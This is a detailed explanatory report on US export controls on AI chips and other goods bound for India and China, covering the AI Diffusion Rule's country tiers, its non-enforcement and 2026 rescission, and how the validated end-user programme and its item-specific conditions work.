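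The rule divided the world into three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 partners: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and 12 European countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany. Most companies based there could use a new licence exception if they certified that they would follow certain rules. China and the other D:5 countries, plus Macau, still faced a presumption of denial. India was in the middle tier with most other countries.

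BIS said it had chosen first-tier countries whose governments had measures in place against diversion and which had an environment where companies would use advanced AI to support shared security and foreign policy interests. Membership of A:5 was not enough. Like India, Poland and Switzerland were in A:5 but were placed in the middle tier.

BIS would have presumed approval for a middle-tier buyer until its country reached a limit, and then denied further applications. The limit was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the national limit was equivalent to:

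790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The same calculation works for the rule's other thresholds.

| Provision | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| National limit, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| National limit after the maximum increase | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| Small-order allowance, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Level above which exporters had to notify BIS of small-order shipments | 3,200,000 | 200 |

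More powerful chips would have used up the limit faster. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so about 20,000 B200s would have reached it.

BIS could double a country's limit if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips. The small-order allowance was a licence exception, so a university or start-up could have bought up to about 1,700 H100s a year without applying. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer instead of through a distributor, and the buyer had to certify that it was within its allowance. BIS planned to count only licensed chips towards the national limit, so small orders would not have used it up. If thirty Indian buyers had each taken their full allowance in one year, together they would have received more chips than the three-year national limit.

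Two other routes could have brought more chips to India. Data-centre operators that BIS approved as validated end-users would have had separate, larger allocations. Companies headquartered in first-tier countries got a presumption of approval that did not depend on the national limit, which would have helped an American cloud company equip a data centre in Mumbai. The limit would mainly have restricted Indian companies without validated status that wanted to build large clusters of their own.

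The 2017 policy of general approval would probably not have helped them. BIS wrote a separate review policy for AI chips, and its policy of denial above a fixed limit is hard to reconcile with general approval. AI chip exports to India, which had needed no licence, would have needed one, and BIS would have refused it once exports reached the limit.

### Indian reactions

The limit was high compared with the Indian government's plans. The IndiaAI Mission, a programme to give researchers and start-ups cheap access to computing power, set out in 2024 to obtain at least 10,000 AI chips. By the end of January 2025 it had secured offers of about 18,700, including some less powerful models.

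India's limit for three years was about 3% of the computing power that OpenAI alone uses now.

The India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, an industry group, also expected little effect at first, but warned that data centres needing several hundred thousand chips might face delays or have to shrink. The concern was reasonable because the rule did not specify limits for the years after 2027, and a company planning a large data centre needs to know whether it can keep adding chips.

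The rule also fit poorly with American diplomacy. In February 2025, when the limits were still due to apply in three months, President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Narendra Modi agreed to draw up a plan for building large-scale AI infrastructure of US origin in India.

### How did the requirement end?

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies before the decision.

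The announcement did not remove the rule from the EAR. For the next 18 months, the regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce. Exporters relied on that promise to ship to India without licences. Morrison Foerster says companies could not be sure whether the parts of the rule that wrote earlier BIS guidance into the regulations still applied.

In its November 2026 rule, BIS formally rescinded the worldwide licence requirement, including for India, with effect from 19 November. It also stated that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The requirement then applied only to the Country Groups it had covered before, none of which includes India, and to five additional countries.

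BIS kept the old rule's licence exception for companies that develop, make or store advanced chips. It also kept the worldwide reach of the direct product rule, under which foreign-made chips remain subject to the EAR.

### Why is India not one of the five added countries?

BIS added Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries because it saw a higher risk of diversion there. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, said the four Southeast Asian countries had served as transshipment networks, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). The Megaspeed investigation in Singapore fits that account. BIS did not add India, which suggests that it does not consider India a comparable route for diverting chips to China.

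India is not free of diversion. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Mumbai pharmaceutical company had shipped more than 1,000 Dell servers designed for AI, worth about $300 million, to Russia that year. Russia is in D:5, so this was the kind of diversion BIS wants to prevent, though not to China. India's value to the United States as a defence partner and a market for American chips may also have helped it, but there is less direct evidence for that than for the difference in smuggling routes.

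India's position could change quickly. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule, and may respond by imposing new licence requirements or lowering their status in the export control system.

For now, most Indian companies can buy even the most advanced Nvidia chips without a licence. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need one. An Indian data centre may also need a licence if it will rent large amounts of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau.

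### What do the 2026 agreements say about AI chips?

On 6 February 2026, the United States and India set out a framework for an interim trade agreement in the *United States-India Joint Statement* (White House, 2026). They said they would "significantly increase trade in technology products", including graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, and other data-centre goods. India also said it intended to buy $500 billion of American products over five years, including energy, aircraft, coking coal and technology.

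The passage on GPUs does not mention US export licences. Aryan (2026) reported in Business Standard that India agreed to end its own restrictive import licensing that delayed or limited sales of American information and communication technology. This should make it easier to import servers, but it does not affect whether an exporter needs permission from BIS.

The framework also provides for cooperation on export controls, according to the South Asian Herald (2026). That could mean closer checks on where chips go after they reach India, which would strengthen the case for continuing not to require a licence. The trade agreement was still unfinished in late November. Deccan Chronicle's *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs* (2026) attributes the renewed talks to changes in American tariffs.

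India also joined the San Francisco Declaration, a US-led agreement, in November. Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) says it aims for cooperation on AI infrastructure, supply chains and technology security. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026) adds that it covers critical minerals, chip design and energy networks, and links it to Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain.

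News of the declaration appeared on 16 November, the day BIS released its new chip rule. But joining such a group does not guarantee access to chips without a licence. Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025, and BIS imposed a licence requirement on the country less than a year later.

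## What is a validated end-user, and how does the status replace a licence?

India's favourable treatment applies to the whole country, but BIS can also approve a single company as a validated end-user. Suppliers can then ship the listed items to that company's listed sites without individual licences.

BIS created the status for China in June 2007 and opened it to India that October. In October 2024, it added a separate form for data centres in other countries and began calling the original form General VEU.

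### Why did BIS create the status?

BIS (2007) introduced the status in the same rule as a new control on military uses in China. The control required exporters to get a licence for certain goods that could otherwise go to China without one, if they knew that the buyer would use them for military purposes. It covered about 20 product groups, including aircraft engines, lasers and inertial navigation systems. BIS had proposed 47 ECCNs but cut the list to 31 after companies objected that Chinese buyers could get many of the items elsewhere.

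BIS presented both measures as part of a policy to help American companies sell to civilian buyers in China without strengthening its armed forces. The legal magazine CCBJ's *Exporting Commercial Goods And Technology To China Under The New Military End-Use* describes the new status as an offset to the controversial restrictions. BIS's cost estimates fit that description, because it expected the military control to affect about $5 million of goods a year and cost exporters at most $500,000, while the new status could save them up to several million dollars a year in licence applications.

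Many companies doubted that the status would be worth having. Some feared that a public list would reveal their best customers to competitors. BIS replied that many Chinese buyers already had several American suppliers, all of which would benefit. Other companies thought that a failed application would amount to being blacklisted. BIS therefore wrote into the regulations that a refusal creates no new licence requirement and does not stop the company from receiving goods under licence. Some commenters also predicted that China's Ministry of Commerce would not let American officials inspect validated companies, and they were soon proved right.

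Commenters had also suggested extending the programme to India and Taiwan. BIS said in June 2007 that it was considering other destinations, and it added India on 1 October. Taiwan is still not eligible. The law firm Barnes Richardson linked India's addition to progress in US-Indian cooperation through the High Technology Cooperation Group, a forum set up in 2002 to increase trade in sensitive goods, and the Next Steps in Strategic Partnership, a 2004 initiative on civil nuclear, space and high-technology trade. The new military end-use control did not apply to India, so validated end-user status there did not offset a new restriction.

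### How does a company get approved?

Section 748.15 of the EAR, BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, sets out the procedure. A company can apply for itself, or a supplier can apply on its behalf. The US government can also nominate a company, which can decline.

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* lists what an application must contain. The applicant describes the company's ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any links to governments or armed forces. It identifies each item by ECCN, with technical specifications and the intended use, and gives the address of every site where the company will use the items. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign a statement committing it to follow the rules on use, keep the required records and allow US officials to inspect its sites.

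The Commerce Department screens the application first. *Export Controls* (2008), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, describes four checks. Officials confirm who owns the company and whether it has complied with past licences, look for adverse information from enforcement cases, consider whether the items suit its business, and check the names with the intelligence agencies.

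The End-User Review Committee then makes the decision. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy are also members. The committee considers:

- whether the company has used goods only for appropriate purposes and complied with US export controls
- whether it can meet the programme's requirements and prevent misuse or diversion of computing resources
- its technology plans and its relationships with US and foreign companies
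- the export controls of the country where it operates.

Members can ask for a visit before they vote. They visited none of the first five companies, which they already knew from long licensing histories.

Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee has 30 days to decide after all its members receive the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information. It must vote unanimously to approve a company or add an item to the company's authorization, but needs only a majority to remove either. The Defense Department alone can therefore block an approval in the committee, but needs other members' support to remove a company. A department that disagrees with the outcome can take the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which also decides licence disputes by majority vote.

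The committee cannot approve items that BIS controls for missile technology or crime control reasons. BIS explained in 2007 that the law required a licence to send these items to China. BIS also wants the items each company receives to match its business. For example, it said a chemical factory should not receive chipmaking equipment under the programme.

AI chips are not in either excluded category, because BIS put their main licence requirement under regional stability. The exclusions would not prevent the committee from adding them to a Chinese company's authorization, but every member would have to agree.

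### How does a shipment work?

Boeing Tianjin Composites, a validated end-user in northern China, may receive certain computer-controlled milling machines without a licence, but only if their accuracy is no better than 13 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). More precise machines still need a licence.

Suppose an American toolmaker wants to sell Boeing Tianjin a machine of this type that is accurate to 15 microns. The toolmaker first checks that the machine and the delivery address match BIS's list. Before its first shipment, it must also get a certification from Boeing Tianjin about how the company will use the goods and comply with the programme's rules.

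The two companies must also agree in writing on when the toolmaker will give notice of shipments. In each notice, the toolmaker lists the goods and their ECCNs and states that they are being shipped under the VEU authorization. One notice can cover several shipments. The toolmaker can then ship the machine without applying to BIS for a licence, but must keep its records for inspection.

If the machine were accurate to 10 microns, or were going to an address not on the list, the toolmaker would have to apply for a licence unless an exception applied.

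After delivery, Boeing Tianjin may use the machine only at its own site or at one in China that it effectively controls, and it needs BIS's authorization to pass the machine on to anyone else. It may also have to meet conditions that BIS set when it approved the company.

A validated end-user in China may use the items only for civil purposes, while one in India has been allowed since January 2017 to use them for civil or military purposes. An approved company in Bangalore could therefore use its items in work for the Indian air force, but Boeing Tianjin could not use its milling machines to make parts for a Chinese fighter jet. Companies in neither country may use the items for activities that part 744 of the EAR restricts, such as work on nuclear weapons or missiles. Approval in one country does not apply in the other.

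Foreign suppliers that reexport goods to a validated end-user must report to BIS by 15 February each year on what they sent, including quantities and values. For direct exports from the United States, BIS can use the electronic filings that exporters already make. It also periodically reviews companies' records and can inspect their sites.

The next table compares the status with an individual licence, drawing mainly on GAO's 2008 comparison.

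| | Individual licence | General VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The exporter | The company that receives the goods |
| Which suppliers can use it | Only the exporter that holds the licence | Any supplier that follows the rules |
| When officials review the buyer | Before they issue each licence | Before they approve the company, then periodically |
| How long it lasts | Generally two years, as of 2008 | Until BIS withdraws it |
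| Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce | Needed for most licensed goods worth more than $50,000, under the 2007 rule | Not needed under the 2007 rule |
| Checks after delivery | Visits to confirm the use and location of particular goods | Broader reviews of records and sites |

The main benefit is that officials do not have to approve each sale. Two validated companies told GAO that this made long-term planning easier because they no longer had to guess whether officials would grant a licence.

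### How can a company lose the status?

The status has no expiry date, as BIS (2011) noted, but BIS can change, suspend or revoke all or part of it. Companies must promptly report any important change in the information they gave when they applied.

A company can lose the status without doing anything wrong. In December 2009, BIS suspended it for Aviza Technology China and for a GE Fanuc site in India because of "material changes at the companies". BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User* (2009) states that neither had engaged in prohibited activities. Suppliers had two weeks to export goods already in transit or waiting to be loaded. After that, they again needed a licence for any item that required one, but BIS did not adopt a stricter policy for reviewing their applications. BIS's conditions on earlier shipments still applied.

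### Which companies are on the list?

BIS's February 2025 list has seven companies in China and one in India. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed three chipmakers, Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), Samsung and SK hynix, effective 31 December 2025, leaving five companies on the list.

| Company | Approved sites | What it may receive |
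|---|---|---|
| Advanced Micro Devices China | Shanghai and Beijing | Software and technology related to chips and computers |
| Applied Materials (China) | Five Chinese cities | Chipmaking equipment and materials, with related software and technology |
| Boeing Tianjin Composites | Tianjin | Milling machines, inspection equipment for composite materials, and related software |
| Lam Research Service | Seven Chinese cities | Parts, software and technology for chipmaking equipment |
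| GE India Industrial | Bangalore | Special alloys, and technology for materials, coatings and gas turbine engines |

The EAR still contained the programme and its list in July 2026, according to *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

None of the five companies' entries covers AI chips. AMD's lists only software and technology, marked D and E respectively in an ECCN, so AMD would need a licence to send its most powerful AI chips to its own engineers in Shanghai.

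AMD still benefits from the status because sending technical information abroad counts as an export. If an engineer in Texas emails controlled technology to a colleague in Shanghai, AMD needs authorization. BIS said in 2007 that a validated end-user's Chinese employees could also receive the approved technology while in the United States.

The entries are specific about location. BIS's *Addition to the List of Validated End-Users* (2010) approved three AMD facilities in China. International Trade Compliance Update reported that BIS had to publish another rule in 2016 to update AMD's entry, partly to add one building at an address it had already approved. The items a company may receive can also vary by site. Applied Materials may receive chipmaking equipment at its depots, but only technology at its Shanghai headquarters.

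GE is the only Indian company on the list. BIS approved it in July 2009, almost two years after India became eligible, and its entry covers no chips or computers. The status would have been of little use for AI chips anyway, because BIS never enforced a licence requirement for sending them to India.

### Did BIS approve the wrong companies?

BIS announced the first five validated end-users in October 2007, all in China. They were Applied Materials China, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), Shanghai Hua Hong NEC, National Semiconductor and BHA Aerocomposite Parts, which was later renamed Boeing Tianjin Composites.

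Three months later, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *In China We Trust?* (2008) argued that two of the five should have failed the vetting. The US research group, which tracks the spread of weapons technology, based its case on company records, court documents and US sanctions notices.

It found that China Electronics Corporation, a state-owned group that also made military electronics, held a majority stake in the chipmaker Hua Hong NEC through a chain of companies. US prosecutors had described one of the group's other subsidiaries as a "technology procurement arm of the People's Liberation Army". The State Department had punished another subsidiary in 2006 under a law against spreading weapons technology to Iran and Syria.

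The Wisconsin Project objected to all three of BHA's owners. AVIC I, a Chinese state company, built fighters and bombers. Boeing had agreed in 2006 to pay a $15 million penalty over alleged unlicensed exports of navigation sensors, some of them to China. Hexcel, an American materials company, had paid $203,400 to settle charges that included three illegal shipments of carbon fabric to China. Under the new programme, Hexcel could send that fabric to BHA without a licence.

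The Wisconsin Project worried that a validated company could import more than it needed and pass the surplus to a military affiliate. Something similar had happened under the licensing system in the 1990s, when American machine tools sold for civilian use ended up at a Chinese factory that made fighter planes and cruise missiles. US officials discovered this because of conditions attached to the export licence. The Wisconsin Project called on Commerce to suspend the programme until GAO had investigated it and Commerce had improved the vetting.

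A US lawmaker asked how the two companies had won approval, according to Export Law Blog (2008). On the same blog, Burns (2008) agreed that choosing Hua Hong NEC looked problematic but defended choosing BHA. AVIC I owned only a third of BHA, and none of the American partners' violations had involved illegal exports to the Chinese military.

In its comments on GAO's review, the Commerce Department answered the wider complaint by saying that none of the five companies was a "Chinese company", because two were subsidiaries of US companies, two were joint ventures with partial Chinese ownership, and one traded on the New York and Hong Kong stock exchanges. It also asked GAO not to call the companies "trusted", saying they had passed a rigorous screening and did not depend on trust. GAO pointed out that the department had used the word itself, including in testimony to Congress that April.

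The Wisconsin Project showed that the two companies had owners and affiliates with reason to want the goods, but not that either company had diverted any. Its case was stronger against Hua Hong NEC, which a military supplier controlled. Commerce's reply that Chinese ownership was "partial" did not answer that case, because a joint venture with partial Chinese ownership can still have a Chinese majority owner.

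Later events also cast doubt on the vetting. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 because of its links to China's military industry, although SMIC was not one of the two companies the Wisconsin Project had singled out. As of February 2025, the validated end-user list still included BHA, under its new name, but not SMIC or Hua Hong NEC.

### Could US officials inspect the Chinese sites?

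Without a licence review for each sale, BIS relied more on checks after delivery. GAO found that BIS had launched the programme without an agreement with China on how to carry out these checks. In October 2007, the month BIS approved the first companies, China's Ministry of Commerce barred companies from hosting foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission. It also asked the United States not to approve any more validated end-users until the two governments had agreed on terms.

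BIS turned to a classified 2004 agreement on visits to companies that received goods under licence. But using the agreement required a statement from the Chinese ministry about the goods, one of the formalities the new programme was supposed to remove. In April 2008, BIS asked the five companies to obtain the statements voluntarily. One company told GAO that some of its suppliers preferred to keep using licences because of the extra paperwork.

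BIS's own procedures were also unfinished. In March 2008, its export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she did not know of any procedures for the inspections. By September, the departments on the committee had still not agreed on how to choose which companies to inspect. GAO recommended suspending the programme in China until BIS had both an agreement and procedures.

The Commerce Department rejected GAO's central claim that the department lacked adequate means of oversight. It argued that the 2004 agreement covered all export control inspections in China, that general procedures for visits already existed, and that it had to tailor each inspection to the company. It said it was negotiating a separate agreement only to spare companies the paperwork. GAO replied that the existing procedures were for checking particular goods shipped under a licence, whereas inspections of validated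 companies were meant to be more comprehensive.

GAO's argument was stronger, since BIS itself had said that being able to conduct meaningful inspections was critical to its long-term support for the programme. But licensing was not a perfect safeguard either. From fiscal year 2002 to 2007, the Commerce Department approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials for China, and 903 of them required a check after delivery. GAO described the checks as limited, and the department did not let it publish how many had taken place.

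The programme nearly collapsed in late 2008, according to *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*, a 2009 China Business Review article by two trade lawyers. BIS had reportedly stopped taking applications and disbanded the office that coordinated the committee's work.

The US and Chinese governments reached a classified agreement on inspections in January 2009. GAO later recorded both parts of its recommendation as implemented, and said Commerce officials had told it that inspections had begun. The lawyers reported that the Chinese ministry would arrange and attend the inspections, and that none seemed to have taken place when they wrote. BIS approved another company in China in April 2009 and the first in India that July.

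### How much trade has used the status?

According to Barnes Richardson, the first five companies had imported nearly $54.3 million of US goods under licence in 2006, about 18% of all licensed US exports to China. The Commerce Department expected that approving five more companies could raise the share to 40%. The lawyers writing in China Business Review said BIS had talked of eventually covering up to 90%.

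Actual use was much lower at first. Over the programme's first nine months, about 6% of US exports of chipmaking equipment to China went under the new status and the rest under licences. By June 2008, only one of the three validated companies that could receive such equipment under the status had done so. One company was still upgrading its administrative systems, and another blamed a downturn in its industry. Suppliers also obtained three licences for goods that they could have shipped without one. In 2009, China Business Review still described the volume of exports under the status as negligible.

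The programme was also supposed to give officials more time to examine less familiar buyers. A Commerce Department official told GAO that this might not happen, because licence applications were rising every year and staff might only manage to keep up with them.

Companies relied on the status much more in later years. When BIS removed the three chipmakers in 2025, it expected their suppliers to submit an extra 1,000 licence applications a year. By comparison, the Commerce Department approved an average of about 240 licences a year between 2002 and 2007 for all chipmaking equipment and materials going to China.

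## What are item-specific conditions, and when do they stop applying?

When BIS approves a company as a validated end-user, it can set item-specific conditions, which are duties and limits on how the company handles particular items. They continue to apply after delivery, but under section 748.15(h) of the EAR they end if the item stops needing a licence for the company's country or qualifies for a licence exception there.

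BIS does not define "item-specific conditions" in section 748.15. Suppose it lets a Chinese aircraft-parts company receive a precision measuring machine without a licence, provided that the company keeps the machine in a locked room and reports its location every year. Those two requirements are item-specific conditions. They bind the company, not its supplier, and cover only that machine.

The table compares them with three other kinds of limit.

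| Kind of limit | Example | Who has to comply | Where BIS sets it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in a list entry | Boeing Tianjin may receive milling machines only if they are no more accurate than 13 microns | Suppliers | Public list of validated end-users |
| General duty | Validated end-users in China may use items only for civil purposes | Every validated end-user in China | Section 748.15 |
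| Item-specific condition | Keep a measuring machine in a locked room (invented) | The company that received the machine | Probably a letter to the company |
| Condition on an ordinary licence | Report to BIS when the goods arrive (invented) | The exporter, or another party that the condition names | The licence |

If a supplier uses Boeing Tianjin's status to ship a machine more precise than the 13-micron limit allows, the shipment itself is a violation. Shipping the measuring machine is lawful, but the company commits a violation if it later leaves the machine in an unlocked room.

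Conditions on an ordinary licence work differently because the exporter usually holds the licence. Under BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses*, the exporter is responsible for all conditions except those directed at someone else. It must tell the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them, and some licences also require it to get their written acknowledgement. A licence for goods has a maximum quantity and value, and now generally lasts four years.

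A validated end-user holds its own authorization, so its supplier does not have to pass on the conditions. The end-user can work out which conditions apply from the supplier's shipment notices.

Some conditions merely repeat the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* gives two examples, a ban on reexporting goods without US permission and a requirement to keep to the end use and end users stated in the application. BIS stopped routinely putting these on licences in December 2014 because the EAR already contained both. When such a condition ends, little changes for the company because the underlying rule still applies.

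### Are the conditions public?

It is unclear where BIS records item-specific conditions. Its *SNAP-R FAQs*, named after its online licensing system, distinguish the conditions of the programme from those of a company's "specific VEU authorization", but do not explain what form that authorization takes.

As of May 2026, BIS allowed an approved data-centre company to show suppliers its "BIS authorization letter" as proof of its status, so BIS probably puts the conditions for companies in China and India in similar letters. Section 748.15 does not require BIS to publish the conditions, and it is unclear whether BIS has ever done so.

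Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding the conditions are, or how many have ended. Some evidence suggests the conditions matter in practice. When BIS suspended two companies' status in 2009, it specified that the conditions on earlier shipments would continue. So a company can lose the benefits of its status and still have to follow conditions on goods it already has.

### What did BIS change in 2012?

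On 17 April 2012, BIS proposed two additions to section 748.15. One would require suppliers to notify validated end-users of shipments, and the other would specify when item-specific conditions end. Two organisations commented before the June deadline, but neither discussed the second proposal. BIS adopted both additions that December in *Revisions to Authorization Validated End-User Provisions* (2012), and they took effect on 18 January 2013.

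Under paragraph (h), the conditions on an item that a validated end-user has already received stop binding the company if either of these things happens:

- the item no longer needs a licence for export or reexport to the company's country
- the item becomes eligible for shipment there under a licence exception.

If the item no longer needs a licence, the company must still follow the rest of the EAR. If a licence exception becomes available, the item is subject to that exception's terms and to the general restrictions on exceptions in section 740.2.

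Whether the conditions end depends on the destination. If BIS stopped requiring a licence to send the measuring machine to India but kept the requirement for China, an Indian company's conditions would end and a Chinese company's would not. The original wording covered only those two countries. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) added data-centre locations that October.

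BIS called paragraph (h) a clarification and gave little argument for it beyond its similarity to section 750.7(i), which already ended conditions on ordinary licences in the same circumstances. The rule makes sense, though, because once the measuring machine no longer needs a licence, a neighbouring company can buy the same machine and keep it in an unlocked room. Making the validated company keep its own machine locked up would cost it money and do little for US security.

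Without paragraph (h), a validated end-user could also have been worse off than a company that bought the same machine under a licence. The licensed buyer's conditions would have ended under section 750.7(i), but no equivalent rule would have ended the validated end-user's conditions. That would have been an odd result for a programme meant to make trade easier for companies the government had already vetted.

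Section 750.7(i) releases exporters, reexporters and foreign recipients who agreed to the conditions, but only from conditions that would not apply without a licence. Paragraph (h) releases the validated end-user without that limit. The difference in wording probably has little practical effect, because requirements the EAR impose on everyone continue to apply under both provisions.

### When exactly do the conditions end, and which ones?

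BIS's FAQ answer does not fully match paragraph (h). In it, BIS applies section 750.7(i) to validated end-users and does not mention paragraph (h), which suggests that the answer predates the 2012 rule.

One difference between the FAQs and paragraph (h) is when conditions end. According to the FAQs, they end on the date BIS publishes the final rule that relaxes the control. Under paragraph (h), they end when the item no longer needs a licence, which should mean the date the new rule takes effect. The two dates can be weeks apart, as with the 2012 rule, which BIS published 30 days before it took effect. A cautious company would keep following its conditions during such a gap. The chip rules of January and November 2026 had no gap because they took effect on the day of publication.

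The FAQs and paragraph (h) also differ on the duties that apply to every validated end-user. According to the FAQs, both the programme's conditions and the company's own conditions stop applying to the item. Paragraph (h) releases companies only from "the conditions associated with the items". A separate paragraph limits items obtained in China under validated end-user status to civil uses, with no exception for items that have since stopped needing a licence.

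Read literally, the regulations could bar a Chinese validated end-user from using an old machine for military work even after BIS had removed every control on that type of machine. A company that bought the same type of machine after that would not face this limit, although it might need a licence under the separate controls on military uses. The FAQs give a more sensible result, but they are only guidance, so a company that relied on them against the wording of the regulations would be taking a risk.

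### Which duties remain?

A company remains liable for any violation it committed before its conditions ended. If BIS removed the licence requirement in June, the aircraft-parts company would still be liable for moving its measuring machine out of the locked room in April, but not for moving it in July.

Records of earlier shipments also remain open to inspection after the licence requirement ends, under paragraph (i), which BIS adopted in the same 2012 rule. Without it, a rule change could make it harder for BIS to investigate a violation from the year before.

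The machine also remains subject to the EAR in most cases. The company may be able to sell it to another business in the same city without asking BIS, but may need a licence to sell it to a buyer in Iran. The Entity List and the controls on nuclear, missile and other prohibited uses still apply after a condition ends.

### What if identical parts arrive under different rules?

A factory may receive the same spare part under its validated end-user status one month and under a supplier's licence the next. If it stores both batches in one bin, it can no longer tell which conditions apply to which part.

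BIS required suppliers' notices partly to address this problem. It said the notices would help companies determine which goods they had received under validated end-user status, and so which conditions they had to follow. BIS added that it was not responding to any violations by existing validated end-users.

One commenter worried that BIS would expect companies to tell identical parts apart. It said that some validated end-users mixed such parts in their inventories and applied the strictest conditions to the whole stock of that product. These companies used standard accounting methods to count how many parts had arrived under each authorization. One such method is first in, first out, which assumes that a company uses its oldest parts first.

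BIS accepted this approach. A validated end-user must track the items it receives under its status, but need not physically distinguish them from identical items received under another authorization.

Suppose a factory receives 600 valves under its validated end-user status and 400 identical ones under a licence. The conditions on the 600 require it to keep the valves on site, while those on the 400 also require an annual report. The factory can mix all 1,000 if it keeps every valve on site, includes them all in the annual report, and keeps a running count for each authorization.

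This also shows why it is useful for sections 748.15(h) and 750.7(i) to work the same way. If BIS stops requiring a licence for the valves, the conditions on all 1,000 end together. If only the licence conditions ended, the factory would have to keep applying the validated end-user conditions to the whole bin or start separating valves that look identical.

The commenters also persuaded BIS to drop a proposed deadline of seven days after each shipment and to allow combined notices. One pointed out that a chip designer and a foundry may exchange a circuit layout many times while fixing errors. BIS confirmed that a notice need not list goods in the same shipment that were sent under a licence or an exception.

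### Is paragraph (h) still in force?

Paragraph (h) is almost certainly still in force after the November 2026 rule, although that rule amended part 748 of the EAR, where the paragraph appears.

The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote much of section 748.15 in January 2025, mainly to create two types of data-centre status. It did not change paragraphs (h) and (i), which have the same wording in the versions BIS published in late 2024 and May 2026. BIS could therefore undo the rule's changes in November 2026 without changing either paragraph.

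BIS did not mention removing either paragraph in its summary of the November rule, and neither did Morrison Foerster in its overview of the main changes. Removing them would also have been hard to explain, because BIS had applied the same principle to ordinary licences since before 2012.

None of the five companies on BIS's list may receive AI chips under its authorization, so applying paragraph (h) to those chips is hypothetical. The conclusions below are interpretations of the paragraph's wording, since no published decision by BIS or a court appears to settle these cases.

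### If BIS removes a licence requirement

In the simplest case, the conditions on an item end because BIS removes the only licence requirement that applies to it. In 2018, BIS stopped requiring a licence for India under one of the national security columns of the Country Chart. If that column was the only reason an item at GE's Bangalore site needed a licence, any conditions on the item would have ended.

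Paragraph (h) applies only when the item no longer needs a licence for the destination. Removing one X from the Country Chart would therefore not have ended the conditions if the item had still needed a licence for another reason.

The FAQs refer only to changes to the Commerce Control List, so they would not clearly have covered the 2018 change, which BIS made to the Country Chart. Paragraph (h) has no such limit, so it should apply whether BIS removes an item from the list, raises a technical threshold or changes the rules for a country.

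The question is harder when a validated end-user is on the Entity List. Suppose BIS removes the licence requirement for sending a machine to China, but this company still needs a licence because of its listing. Paragraph (h) refers to exports "to the PRC or India", or now to a data-centre location, and doesn't mention the buyer. The conditions on the machine the company already has would therefore seem to end, even though it would need a licence for a new one. BIS might object that the item still requires a licence for this company, but paragraph (h) gives that argument little support.

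### If a licence exception becomes available

India gained full access to the Strategic Trade Authorization exception in August 2018. If that made an item an Indian validated end-user already had eligible for the exception, the exception's terms would have replaced the company's original conditions for that item.

The exception's terms seem to replace the original conditions automatically. BIS explained in 2012 that such items become subject to the exception's terms "and not the original conditions". An exception could be more demanding in some respects, for example by requiring a document that the original conditions did not, but paragraph (h) gives the company no right to choose the original conditions instead.

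An exception must also apply to the company receiving the items. Some exceptions cover only certain buyers or uses, so one for government agencies would not cover shipments to a private factory. BIS's 2012 explanation supports this reading because it refers to items that would be eligible for shipment "to the VEU" under an exception.

Paragraph (h) is less clear about what happens if two exceptions become available at once, because it refers only to "the applicable license exception". An exporter can normally choose either when it ships an item, but here the item has already arrived. The company could reasonably follow the exception it would have chosen for a new shipment, and keep a record of its choice in case BIS later disagreed.

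### If BIS only softens its review policy

In January 2026, BIS moved applications to export the H200 and some other chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. If a Chinese validated end-user already had H200s under its authorization, on condition that it did not let other companies use them, the new policy would not have ended that condition.

Under paragraph (h), item-specific conditions stop applying only when the item no longer needs a licence or a licence exception is available. An H200 going to China still needed a licence after the January rule, and BIS had not created an exception for it.

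The conditions would still apply even if BIS had started to presume approval. Under its 2017 policy of general approval for India, a validated end-user there would have had to keep following its conditions, even though BIS would almost certainly have approved a new shipment.

This need not conflict with the purpose of paragraph (h), even though BIS has softened its policy and is presumably less worried about the goods. Under case-by-case review, BIS can still refuse an application or approve it with its own conditions, so a company that bought the same chip the next day might still face conditions. That is quite different from a case in which anyone in the country can buy the chip without a licence.

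BIS can revise an authorization in whole or in part, so a validated end-user in this position could ask BIS to relax its conditions but could not assume that the new review policy had already relaxed them.

### If BIS stops enforcing a requirement

From BIS's announcement in May 2025 until November 2026, the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for India remained in the EAR, but BIS did not enforce it. Suppose BIS had approved an Indian cloud company to receive H100s on condition that it report its customers every quarter, and a supplier had shipped chips under that approval. Could the company have stopped reporting after the announcement?

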